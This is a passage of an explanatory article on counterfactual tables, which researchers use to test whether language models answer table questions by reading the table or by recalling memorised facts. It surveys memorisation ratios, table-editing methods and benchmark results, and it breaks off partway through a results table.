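# Counterfactual tables as a test of whether language models read the data or recall the answer

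## Two ways to get a question about a table right

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and it learns many facts in the process. When a user asks it a question about a table, it can reach the right answer by reading the table or by recalling what it learned in training. Researchers use counterfactual tables to find out which the model is doing. These tables replace some real facts with false but valid values, such as Tokyo as the capital of Kenya.

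A model asked "What is the capital of Kenya?" alongside a correct table of countries and capitals can answer Nairobi by reading the table or by recalling the capital from memory. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is the same either way, and a thousand more questions of this kind would not help, because table and memory agree on every one. If someone changes the table to list Tokyo as Kenya's capital, a model that reads the table answers Tokyo, while a model that relies on memory still answers Nairobi.

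The facts a model holds from training are its *prior knowledge*. Many papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Prior knowledge differs from *contamination*, which is the presence of a test's own tables, questions or answers in the training data. A model can know Kenya's capital without having seen the test. Both can inflate a score, and popular tests don't rule out either. For example, *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced a widely used set of 22,033 questions, all about tables from Wikipedia.

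### The terms, on one pair of tables

The tables below hold three countries and three football clubs.

**Country**

| country_id | name | capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | Paris |
| 2 | Japan | Tokyo |
| 3 | Kenya | Nairobi |

**Club**

| club_id | name | founded | country_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Olympique de Marseille | 1899 | 1 |
| 11 | Urawa Red Diamonds | 1950 | 2 |
| 12 | Gor Mahia | 1968 | 3 |

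*Table question answering* means answering a natural-language question from one or more supplied tables. The survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates retrieval questions, which need only the right cell, from reasoning questions, which need a further step. For example, "When was Gor Mahia founded?" is a retrieval question. "How much older is Marseille than Gor Mahia?" is a reasoning question, because finding the answer (69 years) takes two cells and a subtraction.

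In *tabular inference*, the model gets a statement instead of a question and has to judge whether the table entails it, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. The Club table entails "Gor Mahia is younger than Urawa Red Diamonds" and contradicts "Urawa Red Diamonds is the oldest of the three clubs". It leaves "Gor Mahia has won more league titles than Marseille" undecided. Here too, a model that knows a lot about football may use that knowledge and return a verdict the table doesn't support.

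The column country_id is a *key*, an identifier that picks out one row of the Country table. The same numbers appear in the Club table, so a program can combine a club's row with its country's row. This operation is called a *join*, and it is needed to answer "What is the capital of the country where Gor Mahia plays?" The *schema* contains the names and types of the tables and columns, and the links between tables, but none of the values.

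SQL is the standard language for putting questions to a database of this kind. The Gor Mahia question becomes this query:

```
SELECT Country.capital
FROM Club JOIN Country ON Club.country_id = Country.country_id
WHERE Club.name = 'Gor Mahia';
```

The database software finds Gor Mahia's row, takes the number 3 from it, finds country 3 and returns Nairobi. If someone swaps the capitals of Kenya and Japan in the table, the same query returns Tokyo. The software has no prior knowledge of Kenya, so the false value conflicts with nothing.

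*LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a language model to answer a question about a table. In *direct prompting*, the model gets the table's contents and the question, and produces the answer itself. In *query generation*, the model gets the schema and the question, and writes a query that the database software runs.

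*Exact match* counts an answer as correct only if its text matches the reference answer, and *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge* (2025) lists it among the common measures for table questions. It suits answers of a word or two, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, such as "Nairobi City" for "Nairobi". For longer answers, researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that scores the first model's output. A judge handles differences in wording better but can make mistakes.

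### Altered passages

Two groups published versions of the counterfactual test in 2021, one using passages of prose and the other using tables.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the prose version of this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions paired with a passage containing the answer, kept those whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage. In one example, the original passage reports that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered passage replaces Germany with Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model answered Germany with both passages.

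To turn such cases into a number, Longpre and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. They then sorted its answers on the altered passages into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. Their *memorisation ratio* is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of answers that keep the original and p_s is the share that give the substitute. Suppose that out of 100 altered questions a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20 / 70, or about 29%.

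The formula leaves out the 30 other answers, which is a weakness because such answers made up a large part of the total in the experiments. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers from passages where the substitute was of the same type as the original. In nearly half, the model had produced something that was not in the passage. A few were counted as other answers only because the scoring required an exact match, such as "the astros" when the original was "the Houston Astros".

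The ratio also depended heavily on what the model had been trained on. The main experiments used T5, a Google model that the researchers trained further on a set of real search questions. The ratio was 29.5% on those training questions, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not occurred in the training set. So most of the recall they detected was of the training questions rather than general knowledge of the world. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion, both on training questions and on new questions that shared answers with them. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

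Later experiments with prose got quite different figures. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models many passages per question and found 2–15% memorisation even when every passage was altered. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two results: models held to memory 47% of the time in a figure it attributes to Longpre and colleagues, but followed the passage 96% of the time in a 2024 experiment. It puts the difference down to the quality of the evidence, since the 2024 passages were fluent texts rather than passages with one name swapped out. A model's reliance on memory therefore varies with how the false information is presented, so one experiment cannot establish a fixed rate.

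The table version came from Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*. One of their tables, taken from Wikipedia, gives the release date of the album *Breakfast in America* as 29 March 1979, which contradicts the statement that the album came out at the end of 1979. Changing the month to December makes the table entail the statement. To answer correctly, a model then has to reverse its verdict by judging from the table, because remembering the real release date would mislead it.

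### Altered tasks, and a check on understanding

Whereas the 2021 papers changed facts, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the conditions of a task. It paired each of 11 ordinary tasks with a counterfactual version that requires the same procedure under an unusual condition. For instance, models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or follow code in an imaginary version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. In the arithmetic task, they added two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of the 89 it would be in base 10.

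A model could fail at base 9 arithmetic because it missed the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check*, a much easier question that a model can get right only if it has registered the changed condition. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 and 20 in base 9. If a model passes the check but still gets the sums wrong, misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the failure.

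The results are dated, since they concern models from early 2023, but they show how the check works. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 100.0% on base-10 addition and 23.4% on base-9 addition. It scored 90.0% on the check, which suggests that it mostly knew what base 9 was even though it mostly could not add in it. An instruction to think step by step raised the base-9 score to 38.6%, and sixteen worked examples raised it to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. The procedure was hardly absent from the model if sixteen examples could largely restore it. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist and lie on a continuum.

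Their logic task is the closest to a counterfactual table because it alters facts. They rewrote the premises of 81 problems to violate common sense and asked whether the conclusion still followed. GPT-4's score fell from 93.8% to 74.1%, and it scored 97.4% on the check. This drop is much smaller than the one in arithmetic. Part of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, since Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 addition might be inherently harder than base-10 addition. Table lookups mostly avoid this problem because copying "Tokyo" out of a cell takes no more skill than copying "Nairobi".

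More recent tests have found drops of very different sizes. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 74.80% to 41.20% on problems with contrary-to-fact rules. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the real names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages with invented ones, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped only from 95.67% to 92.30%. About 2% of its wrong answers to reasoning questions about the invented passages were the real-world fact. But a model has little to recall about an invented person, so this experiment is more a measure of how much familiar material helps than of how a model handles a table that contradicts what it remembers.

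### The counterfactual gap

The standard measure for tables is simpler than the memorisation ratio. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, whose benchmark ContraTable puts matched questions to a real football database and to an altered copy, call it the *counterfactual gap*: accuracy on the original tables minus accuracy on the counterfactual tables, in percentage points. For example:

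- Original tables: 180 of 200 answers correct, or 90%.
- Counterfactual tables: 150 of 200 answers correct, or 75%.

The gap is 15 points. A model that relied only on the tables should have a gap near zero, provided the altered tables are no harder to use. *TABPERT* (Jain, Rai and colleagues, 2021) reports that humans came close to this on tabular inference, scoring 84.8% with original tables and 85.8% with counterfactual ones.

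Every mistake on the altered tables widens the gap by the same amount, whatever the wrong answer was. In the example, the model made 50 such mistakes. If it answered Nairobi where the table had Tokyo, it made an *intrusion error*, meaning it gave the real-world fact that the edit removed. If it answered Paris, it probably read the wrong row. A model could therefore show a large gap with a memorisation ratio of zero.

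A *closed-book baseline* is the model's accuracy when it gets the question without the table. It helps distinguish reading from recall by showing which facts the model could have remembered. If a model cannot name a player's birthplace without the table, memory of the true birthplace is unlikely to explain its mistake when the table gives a false one.

A small gap is not always a good sign either, because a model that gets most questions wrong on the original tables has little accuracy left to lose. Tighidet and colleagues make this point about their own paired scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, lost only 1.37 points when the material became fictitious, but it ranked seventh of the nine models they tested.

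### Why the source of an answer matters

People give a model a table because it holds information the model lacks, or because they want an answer that takes the table's values as given. Wang and Liu note that these values may be private, local, recently updated or hypothetical, and that they may deliberately differ from public knowledge in simulation, what-if analysis, data cleaning and software testing.

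A table may be more recent than most of the text a model learned from. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model that learned mostly from text written between those dates could answer Nur-Sultan even when an up-to-date table lists Astana. Answering from memory is a more serious error in a what-if analysis. A company that wants to see its costs with the head office in another city enters a false location deliberately, and a model that puts the real one back without saying so answers a different question. The result looks plausible, so the mistake is hard to spot. A test on true, familiar facts doesn't reveal this problem, because answering from memory only raises the score there.

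Researchers disagree about what a counterfactual gap means and what to do about it. Some take it as evidence that the model recalls what it learned even when the table contradicts that knowledge. Gupta and colleagues concluded this about a model from 2021, and Wang and Liu argue for it using models from 2026.

Another view is that much of the gap comes from the strangeness of the altered inputs and from the scoring. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had models turn true and false facts into sentences. Sentences from false facts scored about 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, and the difference more than tripled with a different LLM judge.

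The remaining view is that, whatever causes the gap, the safest remedy is to keep the table's values away from the model. Kulkarni and colleagues show the model only the schema and leave the database software to fetch the answer, so the model never sees which city the table lists as Kenya's capital.

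## How facts in a table are changed without breaking it

Researchers disagree about what the counterfactual gap means, but they build their tables in much the same way. They change some of the facts and try to keep the rest of the task the same, because any other difference between the two versions could also lower accuracy. A careless edit can leave a question with two defensible answers or none, and a mistake on such a question is not evidence that the model answered from memory.

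### Rotating three capitals

The tables below link the three countries of the previous section to three footballers.

**Country (original)**

| country_id | name | code | capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | FRA | Paris |
| 2 | Japan | JPN | Tokyo |
| 3 | Kenya | KEN | Nairobi |

**Player**

| player_id | name | birth_date | country_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Kylian Mbappé | 1998-12-20 | 1 |
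| 22 | Takefusa Kubo | 2001-06-04 | 2 |
| 23 | Michael Olunga | 1994-03-26 | 3 |

The country_id in the Player table gives each player's country of citizenship. To answer "What is the capital of Michael Olunga's country?", the database software runs this query:

```
SELECT Country.capital
FROM Player JOIN Country ON Player.country_id = Country.country_id
WHERE Player.name = 'Michael Olunga';
```

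This query returns Nairobi, like the earlier one about Gor Mahia. For the counterfactual version, each capital moves down one row, and Nairobi moves from the last row to the first.

**Country (counterfactual)**

| country_id | name | code | capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | FRA | Nairobi |
| 2 | Japan | JPN | Paris |
| 3 | Kenya | KEN | Tokyo |

Everything else stays the same, including the query, which now returns Tokyo. The answer for Mbappé likewise changes from Paris to Nairobi, and the answer for Kubo from Tokyo to Paris.

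A rotation has some advantages over typing in new values. Every entry is still a real capital, so the column looks normal. Each capital still belongs to exactly one country, so the reverse question, "Which country has Tokyo as its capital?", still has a single answer. No country keeps its own capital, which a random shuffle would not guarantee. A shuffle leaves one value in its old place on average, whatever the column's length, and in a long column it moves every value only about 37% of the time.

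The program that makes the edit has to take all the new values from the original column. If it writes Tokyo into Kenya's row and then replaces every Tokyo with Paris, Kenya ends up with Paris.

### What makes an edit valid

An edit of this kind has to meet six conditions:

- The schema and data types stay the same, so a birth date is still a date in the birth_date column.
- Every key still matches a row in the table it refers to, so all the joins work.
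- The edited tables do not contradict themselves.
- Fields that express the same fact, such as a country's name and its code, change together.
- The reference answer comes from the edited data.
- The new answer differs from the old one, if the pair is to separate reading from recall.

A program can easily check the schema, types and keys. Contradictions are harder to catch because you have to know what the columns mean. For example, the format of two dates doesn't show that a person's birth must come before their death. Whether the answer changes depends on the question as well as the table. The rotation makes the question about Olunga's capital useful, but not a question about Olunga's date of birth.

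### Four edits that go wrong

Suppose someone changes Kenya's country_id from 3 to 8 but doesn't update the Player table. Olunga's row still contains 3, which no longer matches any country, so the query returns nothing. The question no longer has an answer, so any city a model names is wrong. Database software can reject such an edit if the database's designer has declared the link between the two tables. Comma-separated text files, a common way to share data, have no such protection.

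Pointing Olunga's row at another existing country is a legitimate edit, and it makes the test more informative. In the rotated tables, a model could reach Tokyo without using the Player table, by remembering that Olunga is Kenyan and reading only the capital. If his country_id changes from 3 to 2, the correct answer becomes Paris, which the edited table lists as Japan's capital. A model that remembers his citizenship but reads the capital answers Tokyo, and a model that remembers both answers Nairobi, so the wrong answer shows which of these the model did. Changing the number to 1 instead would make the correct answer Nairobi, because the rotation gave Nairobi to France. The two edits would cancel out, and a model answering purely from memory would be right.

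Another faulty edit changes a country's name but not its code. If Kenya becomes Brazil in the name column but the code is still KEN, the table supports two answers to the question "What is Michael Olunga's country?" The reference answer is Brazil. A model that answers Kenya may have read the code, but the scoring would record an intrusion error because Kenya is also the real-world answer.

An edited birth date can contradict a record in another table. Mbappé made his professional debut for Monaco on 2 December 2015, aged 16. If an edit changes his birth date to 20 December 2018 and a table of matches includes that game, the tables show him playing three years before he was born. A program that calculates his age at his debut gets a negative number. A model that answers 16 may have recalled his real age, or it may have treated 2018 as a typing error, which would be reasonable.

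A smaller change avoids the contradiction. With a birth date of 27 November 1998, Mbappé would have been 17 at his debut, which is false but possible. If the date were changed to 17 December instead, he would still have been 16, so the table would contain a false date but the correct answer to the question about his age would not change.

The answer to a yes/no question often stays the same when the tables change. The answer to "Is Paris the capital of Michael Olunga's country?" is no in both the original tables, where the capital is Nairobi, and the rotated ones, where it is Tokyo. A model gets it right both times whether it reads the tables or recalls the fact. "Is Tokyo the capital of Michael Olunga's country?" is a better question because the answer changes from no to yes.

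Questions whose answers stay the same after the edit make the counterfactual gap look smaller than it should. If 40 of 200 question pairs have unchanged answers, a model that answers everything from perfect memory would score 100% on the original tables and 20% on the counterfactual ones, a gap of 80 points instead of 100. If half the answers stayed the same, the gap would be only 50 points. These pairs are still useful as a control. A model can answer them correctly by recalling the old answer, so if accuracy falls on them too, something else is causing the fall.

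### Swapping rows between infoboxes

When Gupta and colleagues built counterfactual tables for tabular inference, they had to keep each edited table from contradicting itself and determine whether each statement was still true of it. They did both by moving facts and statements together.

Gupta and colleagues used InfoTabS, a dataset of 23,738 statements about 2,540 Wikipedia infoboxes, the summary boxes that accompany many articles. Each infobox has a title and two columns, with names such as Length on the left and values on the right. Crowd workers first marked which rows a reader needs to judge each statement. In 82.4% of cases, at least three of the five workers marked the same rows. Gupta and colleagues then looked for statements about different infoboxes that depended on a row with the same name, and swapped that row's values between the infoboxes.

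One of their examples uses the album *Breakfast in America* and the film *Bridesmaids*:

| Title | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast in America | 46:06 | 125 minutes |
| Bridesmaids | 125 minutes | 46:06 |

In the original data, a statement gives *Bridesmaids* a running time of over three hours, which the table contradicts. The edit moves the film's actual running time, 125 minutes, to the album *Breakfast in America* and replaces the film's title in the statement with the album's. Because both changes are made together, the table still contradicts the statement, and nobody has to judge it again.

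Moving facts from one table to another works only if all the evidence for a statement moves together. For example, confirming that *Breakfast in America* is a pop album lasting 46 minutes requires both the Genre and Length rows. If only the length moves to the table for *Bridesmaids*, nothing in that table supports the claim that the film is a pop album.

The example also fails to separate reading from recall, because changing the fact in the table doesn't change the correct verdict. The real album lasts 46 minutes, so a model that ignores the table and recalls the true length also rejects the statement that the album lasts over three hours.

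Gupta and colleagues also swapped titles. They changed the album's title to *Bridesmaids* in both the table and the statements but left the rows unchanged, so the rows are as consistent with each other as before. Some of the resulting statements separate reading from recall. For example, the table now supports the claim that *Bridesmaids* is a 46-minute pop album, which anyone who remembers the film would reject. Other statements don't, such as the claim that *Bridesmaids* came out at the end of 1979. That is false according to the table, which gives 29 March 1979, and false of the film, which came out in 2011.

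For this reason, the hand-edited part of the dataset is the most useful. Three annotators changed tables so that a statement the table had supported became false, or the reverse. They produced 885 examples from the training data and 942 from a test set. They left out undecided statements because most concern information missing from the table, and an annotator would have to invent new rows to settle them.

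Manual editing also introduced errors. When the annotators checked one another's labels, they found 88.45% correct in the training examples and 86.57% in the test examples. If the remaining labels are wrong, a model that reads every table perfectly would score only about 87% on the test examples. The edits don't account for all of this error, since human judges matched the labels 84% of the time on the unedited test set, which also includes undecided statements. Gupta and colleagues also accept that a few of the tables with swapped rows may contain contradictions, though they expect none in the rows that matter for each statement.

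### Repairs by hand and rules in advance

Automatic shuffling is fast, but it easily puts dates in an impossible order. *Breakfast in America* was recorded from May to December 1978 and released in March 1979. If shuffling replaces its release date with that of a 1975 album, the table shows it being released three years before it was recorded. Jain and colleagues point out that birth, marriage and death dates have the same problem, and that there are too many such constraints for a program to enforce them all.

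Their editing tool, TabPert, therefore has a program shuffle the values first, and an annotator then repairs the result in a web browser by dragging values from one cell to another. The tool blocks moves between different types of field, such as moving a person's name into a date of birth. For each value, it logs whether the value came from the same table, whether it came from the same kind of table, whether it came from a row with the same name, and whether the annotator then edited it, so researchers can compare kinds of edit. Annotating a table with nine statements took about 7 minutes with TabPert and more than 40 in a spreadsheet.

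One edit made with the tool changes the table for the film *Flatliners*. The original table lists a box office of $61.3 million and a budget of $26 million, which supports the statement that the film made more than double its budget. The edited table lists $140.7 million and $85 million. Both numbers are higher, but the film now makes only about 1.7 times its budget, so the statement is false. A model has to compare the two new values to get this right, because the higher box office alone doesn't settle whether the statement is true.

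Another approach is to write the constraints down before editing the tables. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Data Augmentation Framework for Enhancing Tabular Reasoning*, listed rules for each kind of infobox. A person's birth date must come before the death date, a city's lowest elevation cannot be above its highest, and a film's budget cannot be negative. A program then altered the tables at random within these rules, by replacing or adding a value or by deleting or inserting a whole row.

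One example is the actor Janet Leigh, who was born on 6 July 1927 and died on 3 October 2004. The program kept her birth date and took a new death date, 13 January 1994, from another person's table. The new date is still after her birth, so the edit passes the rule. Her age at death drops from 77 to 66, so the statement that she lived to be over 70 changes from true to false.

Kumar and colleagues made five altered versions of each original table, for a total of 10,182 tables, and generated nearly 1.5 million statements from 660 sentence templates. Most of the human work went into the rules and constraints. When an annotator checked about 1,300 of the statements, over 99% had the correct label, compared with 87% for manual edits. But sentences from templates are probably easier to judge than sentences people wrote freely. Also, the rules prevent only the contradictions that someone anticipated.

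### ContraTable: a database in two versions

An infobox describes one person, film or album, so most of its facts stand alone. In a database, one fact can matter to thousands of rows in other tables. Wang and Liu built ContraTable from data on Transfermarkt, a football website, covering more than 37,000 players, 400 clubs, 80,000 games and 99,000 transfers. They concentrated on transfers from 2023 to 2025 and edited three tables:

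| Table | What changes |
|---|---|
| Country | capital, continent, confederation (the regional football body, such as UEFA in Europe) |
| Club | country, domestic competition, stadium |
| Player | citizenship, birth information, date of birth, preferred foot, height |

For values from a fixed set, such as capitals, they used one-to-one chain swaps, which work like the rotation above. Each value is replaced by a different one from the same set, and no replacement is used twice. Country names and codes change together. Numbers and dates change by small amounts, and the records of transfers and game events stay the same. The identifiers don't change either, so every join still works.

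Small changes to dates make contradictions with the match records less likely, but they also leave some answers unchanged. Any change to a player's date of birth alters the answer to a question that asks for the exact date, but some of ContraTable's questions ask for the year in a date or for a player's age. If an edit moved every birth date by ten days, the year of birth would change for only about 3% of players. Wang and Liu do not give the size of their changes or the number of questions whose answers stayed the same.

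The 214 question templates fall into three levels, according to the database operations they need. The examples come from Wang and Liu:

| Level | Templates | What the question requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | Reading one row of one table, sometimes with a simple calculation | The capital of a given country |
| 2 | 79 | Joining tables to look up a fact about a given player, club or event | The capital of a given player's country of citizenship |
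| 3 | 74 | Working out which rows matter, then counting, ordering or comparing them | Whether a player's club and citizenship countries were on the same continent on a given date |

The Level 2 example is the question about Olunga. The Level 3 example is harder because the model must first work out from the transfer records which club the player belonged to on that date, then look up the two countries and compare their continents.

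Wang and Liu first chose the facts, the joins and the level for each template. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted the wording, which Wang and Liu revised before picking the names to fill the gaps. A program, rather than GPT-5.5, then calculated the reference answer from each database and retrieved the rows that support it. Kulkarni and colleagues also computed their answers by program, running SQL on a database they built from infoboxes. Their test set has 578 original and 699 counterfactual questions.

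The model under test receives the question and an excerpt from each table it needs. The excerpt always contains the rows that hold the answer, plus others that Wang and Liu sampled as distractors. They instruct the model to use only these tables, but don't tell it whether the tables are original or counterfactual. The model must give a short answer and a brief explanation, and both are scored, partly because a model can get a yes/no question right for the wrong reason.

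The question about continents shows why a safeguard is needed. Suppose the edit replaces every "Europe" with "Asia", every "Asia" with "Africa", and so on. Two countries that shared a continent before still share one afterwards, so this change alone never alters the answer. The answer can change only because ContraTable also edits players' citizenship and clubs' countries.

### Do the two halves of a pair match?

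The comparison between the two databases is cleanest if both questions in a pair name the same player, club or country. Wang and Liu don't make clear whether the questions do. They fill each template on both databases with the same random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, and describe the wording as identical, but they also write that they derive the placeholders independently from each database. These statements can both be true, because a program choosing a random Kenyan citizen may pick a different player with the same seed once the edit has changed who counts as Kenyan.

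If the names do differ, some of the gap could come from one question being easier than its partner. For example, one player may have a single transfer on record and another may have five. Each level has 61 to 79 questions per database, so each question is worth 1.3 to 1.6 points, and a handful of uneven pairs could noticeably change the result. There is no obvious reason why the harder names would all be in the counterfactual database, so uneven pairs are more likely to add noise than to create a gap where none exists. Different names would still prevent anyone from checking, question by question, whether a model that knew the original answer gave it again after the edit.

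It is similarly unclear which club fields change together. Wang and Liu write that closely related fields do, with country names and codes as their example, but they do not specify whether this includes a club's country, domestic competition and stadium. Baselight's *Football Data From Transfermarkt*, a listing of a smaller version of the same dataset, shows where these fields could conflict. In that version, the club table has no country column, and a club's country is determined by the competition it plays in. The player table repeats the competition of each player's current club, so moving a club to another league means updating its players' rows too.

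The game records in that version have their own columns for competition and stadium. If an edit moves a Spanish club to the Japanese league but leaves the game records unchanged, they still show the club playing league matches in Spain, at its old ground. The club table also stores each squad's average age and number of foreign players. ContraTable edits the birth dates, citizenships and club countries that these figures depend on, so they would be out of date unless recalculated.

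ContraTable's own files may avoid some of these clashes. They include a separate country table, for example, so their layout is at least partly different. A clash also matters only when the model sees both conflicting values, which is least likely at Level 1, where it sees a single table. At Levels 2 and 3 it sees several tables at once, so any remaining contradictions would lower accuracy mostly on the questions that are already harder.

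## The view that falling accuracy reveals answers from memory

According to the memory view, the counterfactual gap is a sign that a model got some of its correct answers from prior knowledge, and that those answers became wrong when the table was changed.

### The argument from controlled changes

Gupta and colleagues start from the principle that a system that reasons from evidence should "demonstrate expected, predictable behavior in response to controlled changes to its inputs". If someone changes the table row that settles a statement, the verdict should change accordingly. If someone deletes that row, the verdict should become undecided, while deleting an unrelated row should make no difference. A model that fails these tests isn't basing its verdicts on the table, however accurate it is. Passing them proves less, since the model might still fail a test that no one has thought of yet.

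The view allows models to use some prior knowledge. To judge whether an album released in December 1979 came out at the end of the year, a model has to know that December is the last month. Gupta and colleagues accept this, but they want the table to be the primary evidence.

The people Jain and colleagues tested did about equally well with original and counterfactual tables, while the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, fell from 78.91% to 61.26%. This suggests that the model's accuracy didn't fall simply because false tables are harder to use.

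Unfamiliar content could also lower accuracy, but an experiment by Tighidet and colleagues suggests that conflict with memory has its own effect. They replaced varying shares of the names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half, then partly recovered as it rose from half to all. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should have kept falling. They attribute the pattern to half-altered passages still mentioning familiar people and places but contradicting what the model has memorized about them. A table that lists Tokyo as Kenya's capital likewise contradicts memorized facts about familiar places.

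### RoBERTa on edited infoboxes

The 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest because RoBERTa-large, unlike the models people use today, doesn't write answers. Gupta and colleagues trained it on InfoTabS examples to choose one of three verdicts on a statement. They turned each row of an infobox into a sentence, such as "The Length of Breakfast in America is 46:06", and gave the model these sentences and the statement. On the standard test set, it chose the right verdict 74.88% of the time, about 9 points below human judges.

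They also trained a second copy of the model on the statements alone, without any tables. Without the undecided statements, the two models' accuracies on the standard test set were:

| Tables | Full model | Statement-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.99% | 60.89% |
| Counterfactual, same verdict | 69.65% | 58.19% |
| Counterfactual, reversed verdict | 44.01% | 27.68% |

False facts alone did little harm, since the full model lost only about 2 points of accuracy when the edit left the correct verdict unchanged. When the edit reversed the verdict, the model lost 28 points and did worse than guessing at random between the two verdicts. One would expect this pattern from a model that often returns the same verdict whatever the table contains.

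Memory could cause this behaviour, but so could the wording of the statements. Crowd workers wrote them, and people tend to phrase false statements differently from true ones. In other datasets, for example, words such as "not" are more common in statements that the evidence contradicts. The statement-only model could learn such patterns, and it reached 60.89% without access to the tables. But the annotators reversed verdicts by editing the table and leaving the statement alone, so this model gave the same verdict before and after each edit and could be right only one of the two times. On examples from its own training data, its accuracy dropped from 99.94% to 0.06% after the edits.

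### Separating memory from wording

To find errors that the wording could not explain, Gupta and colleagues compared three results for each pair of original and hand-edited tables: the full model's verdict on each table, and the statement-only model's verdict on the original. These are the pairs in which the full model was right about only one of the two tables:

| Full model, original table | Full model, edited table | Statement-only model, original | Share of all pairs |
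|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | 11.79% |
| right | wrong | right | 33.12% |
| wrong | right | wrong | 11.43% |
| wrong | right | right | 6.48% |

Gupta and colleagues' main evidence for memory is the 11.79% in the first row. For these statements, the statement-only model did not give the original verdict, but the full model gave it both before the edit and after, when the table no longer supported it. The researchers attribute these errors to prior knowledge. In the second row, the wording alone could have produced the errors. The researchers believe that memory contributed there too, but this comparison can't show it. The first-row errors make up about a quarter of the cases in which an edit turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

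Even that quarter is uncertain, because the attribution depends on ruling out other explanations, and some remain. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the model knew the facts in question. By the annotators' own check, about 13% of the labels on these edited tables were wrong, so some of the supposed errors may have been correct verdicts. The model also made the opposite change almost as often, getting the true table wrong and the false one right in 11.43% of pairs. Memory of the true facts can't explain those cases. Wording can explain some of them, because a clue that points to the wrong verdict before a reversal often points to the right one afterwards. But a model that was guessing would also make both changes about equally often, so guessing may account for part of the 11.79%.

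The model made at least some use of its tables. The shares above, together with the overall accuracies, imply that it was right about both tables in roughly 27% of pairs. If it had ignored the tables altogether, it could never have been right about both in a pair with opposite verdicts.

Accuracy can fall even when memory and the table agree. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues edited the statements and left the tables alone, for instance by changing the length of *Breakfast in America* from 46 minutes to 56. Both the table and an accurate memory of the album contradict the new statement. When such edits reversed the correct verdict, the full model's accuracy still fell by about 17 points, from 68.94% to 51.48%. It fell by 28 points when edits to the table reversed the verdict. The two tests used different examples, so the 11-point difference is only a rough guide to how much memory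 might add to the drop.

Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller set. Accuracy fell from 79.13% to 46.09% when annotators reversed verdicts by changing the table, and from 75.74% to 58.30% when they did so by rewording the statement. Given the edited table for *Flatliners*, which belongs to the first group, the model still judged that the film had made more than double its budget, although the new figures didn't support this. It could have remembered that the film was profitable or missed the change.

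### Deleting the evidence

Gupta and colleagues also deleted the rows that crowd workers had marked as necessary for judging a statement, so the verdict should have become undecided. On average over three test sets, RoBERTa-large did not change its verdict to undecided for 75.80% of the statements it had judged supported and 78.64% of those it had judged contradicted. In most of these cases, it kept its original verdict.

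To see which rows the model depended on, they then deleted rows one at a time and counted a row as evidence if its removal changed the verdict. In 46% of 4,600 examples, no single deletion changed the verdict. The model was right about 70% of the examples, but it both used all of the relevant rows and got the right verdict in only 21%.

This is strong evidence that the model often didn't read the rows it needed, but weaker evidence that it remembered the facts. A model that gives the same verdict after the relevant rows are deleted may be relying on memory or on the wording of the statement, and Gupta and colleagues attribute these results to statistical patterns in the data. The deletion test also suggests an explanation other than memory for some of the 11.79%. If a model reaches the right verdict by relying on an irrelevant row, and an annotator edits the relevant one, the model will give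 the same verdict, which is now wrong.

Row order also affected the verdicts, although it carries no information in an infobox. Shuffling the rows changed about 12% of "supported" verdicts, 11% of "contradicted" ones and 9% of "undecided" ones. A model this unstable will make some mistakes after any edit.

### ContraTable, level by level

Wang and Liu apply the same argument to ten newer models that write their own answers. Two are commercial, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, which are among their companies' lighter models. The other eight are small open models that people can run on their own computers. None of the ten was trained on ContraTable's questions, so they could not learn its authors' habits, as RoBERTa could with InfoTabS.

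The prompt restricts the model to the supplied tables, contains no worked examples and doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. The short answer comes before the explanation, so the model commits itself before it has written out any working. These are the counterfactual gaps, in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Model | Level 1: one table | Level 2: joins | Level 3: joins plus counting, ordering or comparing |
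|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1.64 | 6.33 | 5.40 |
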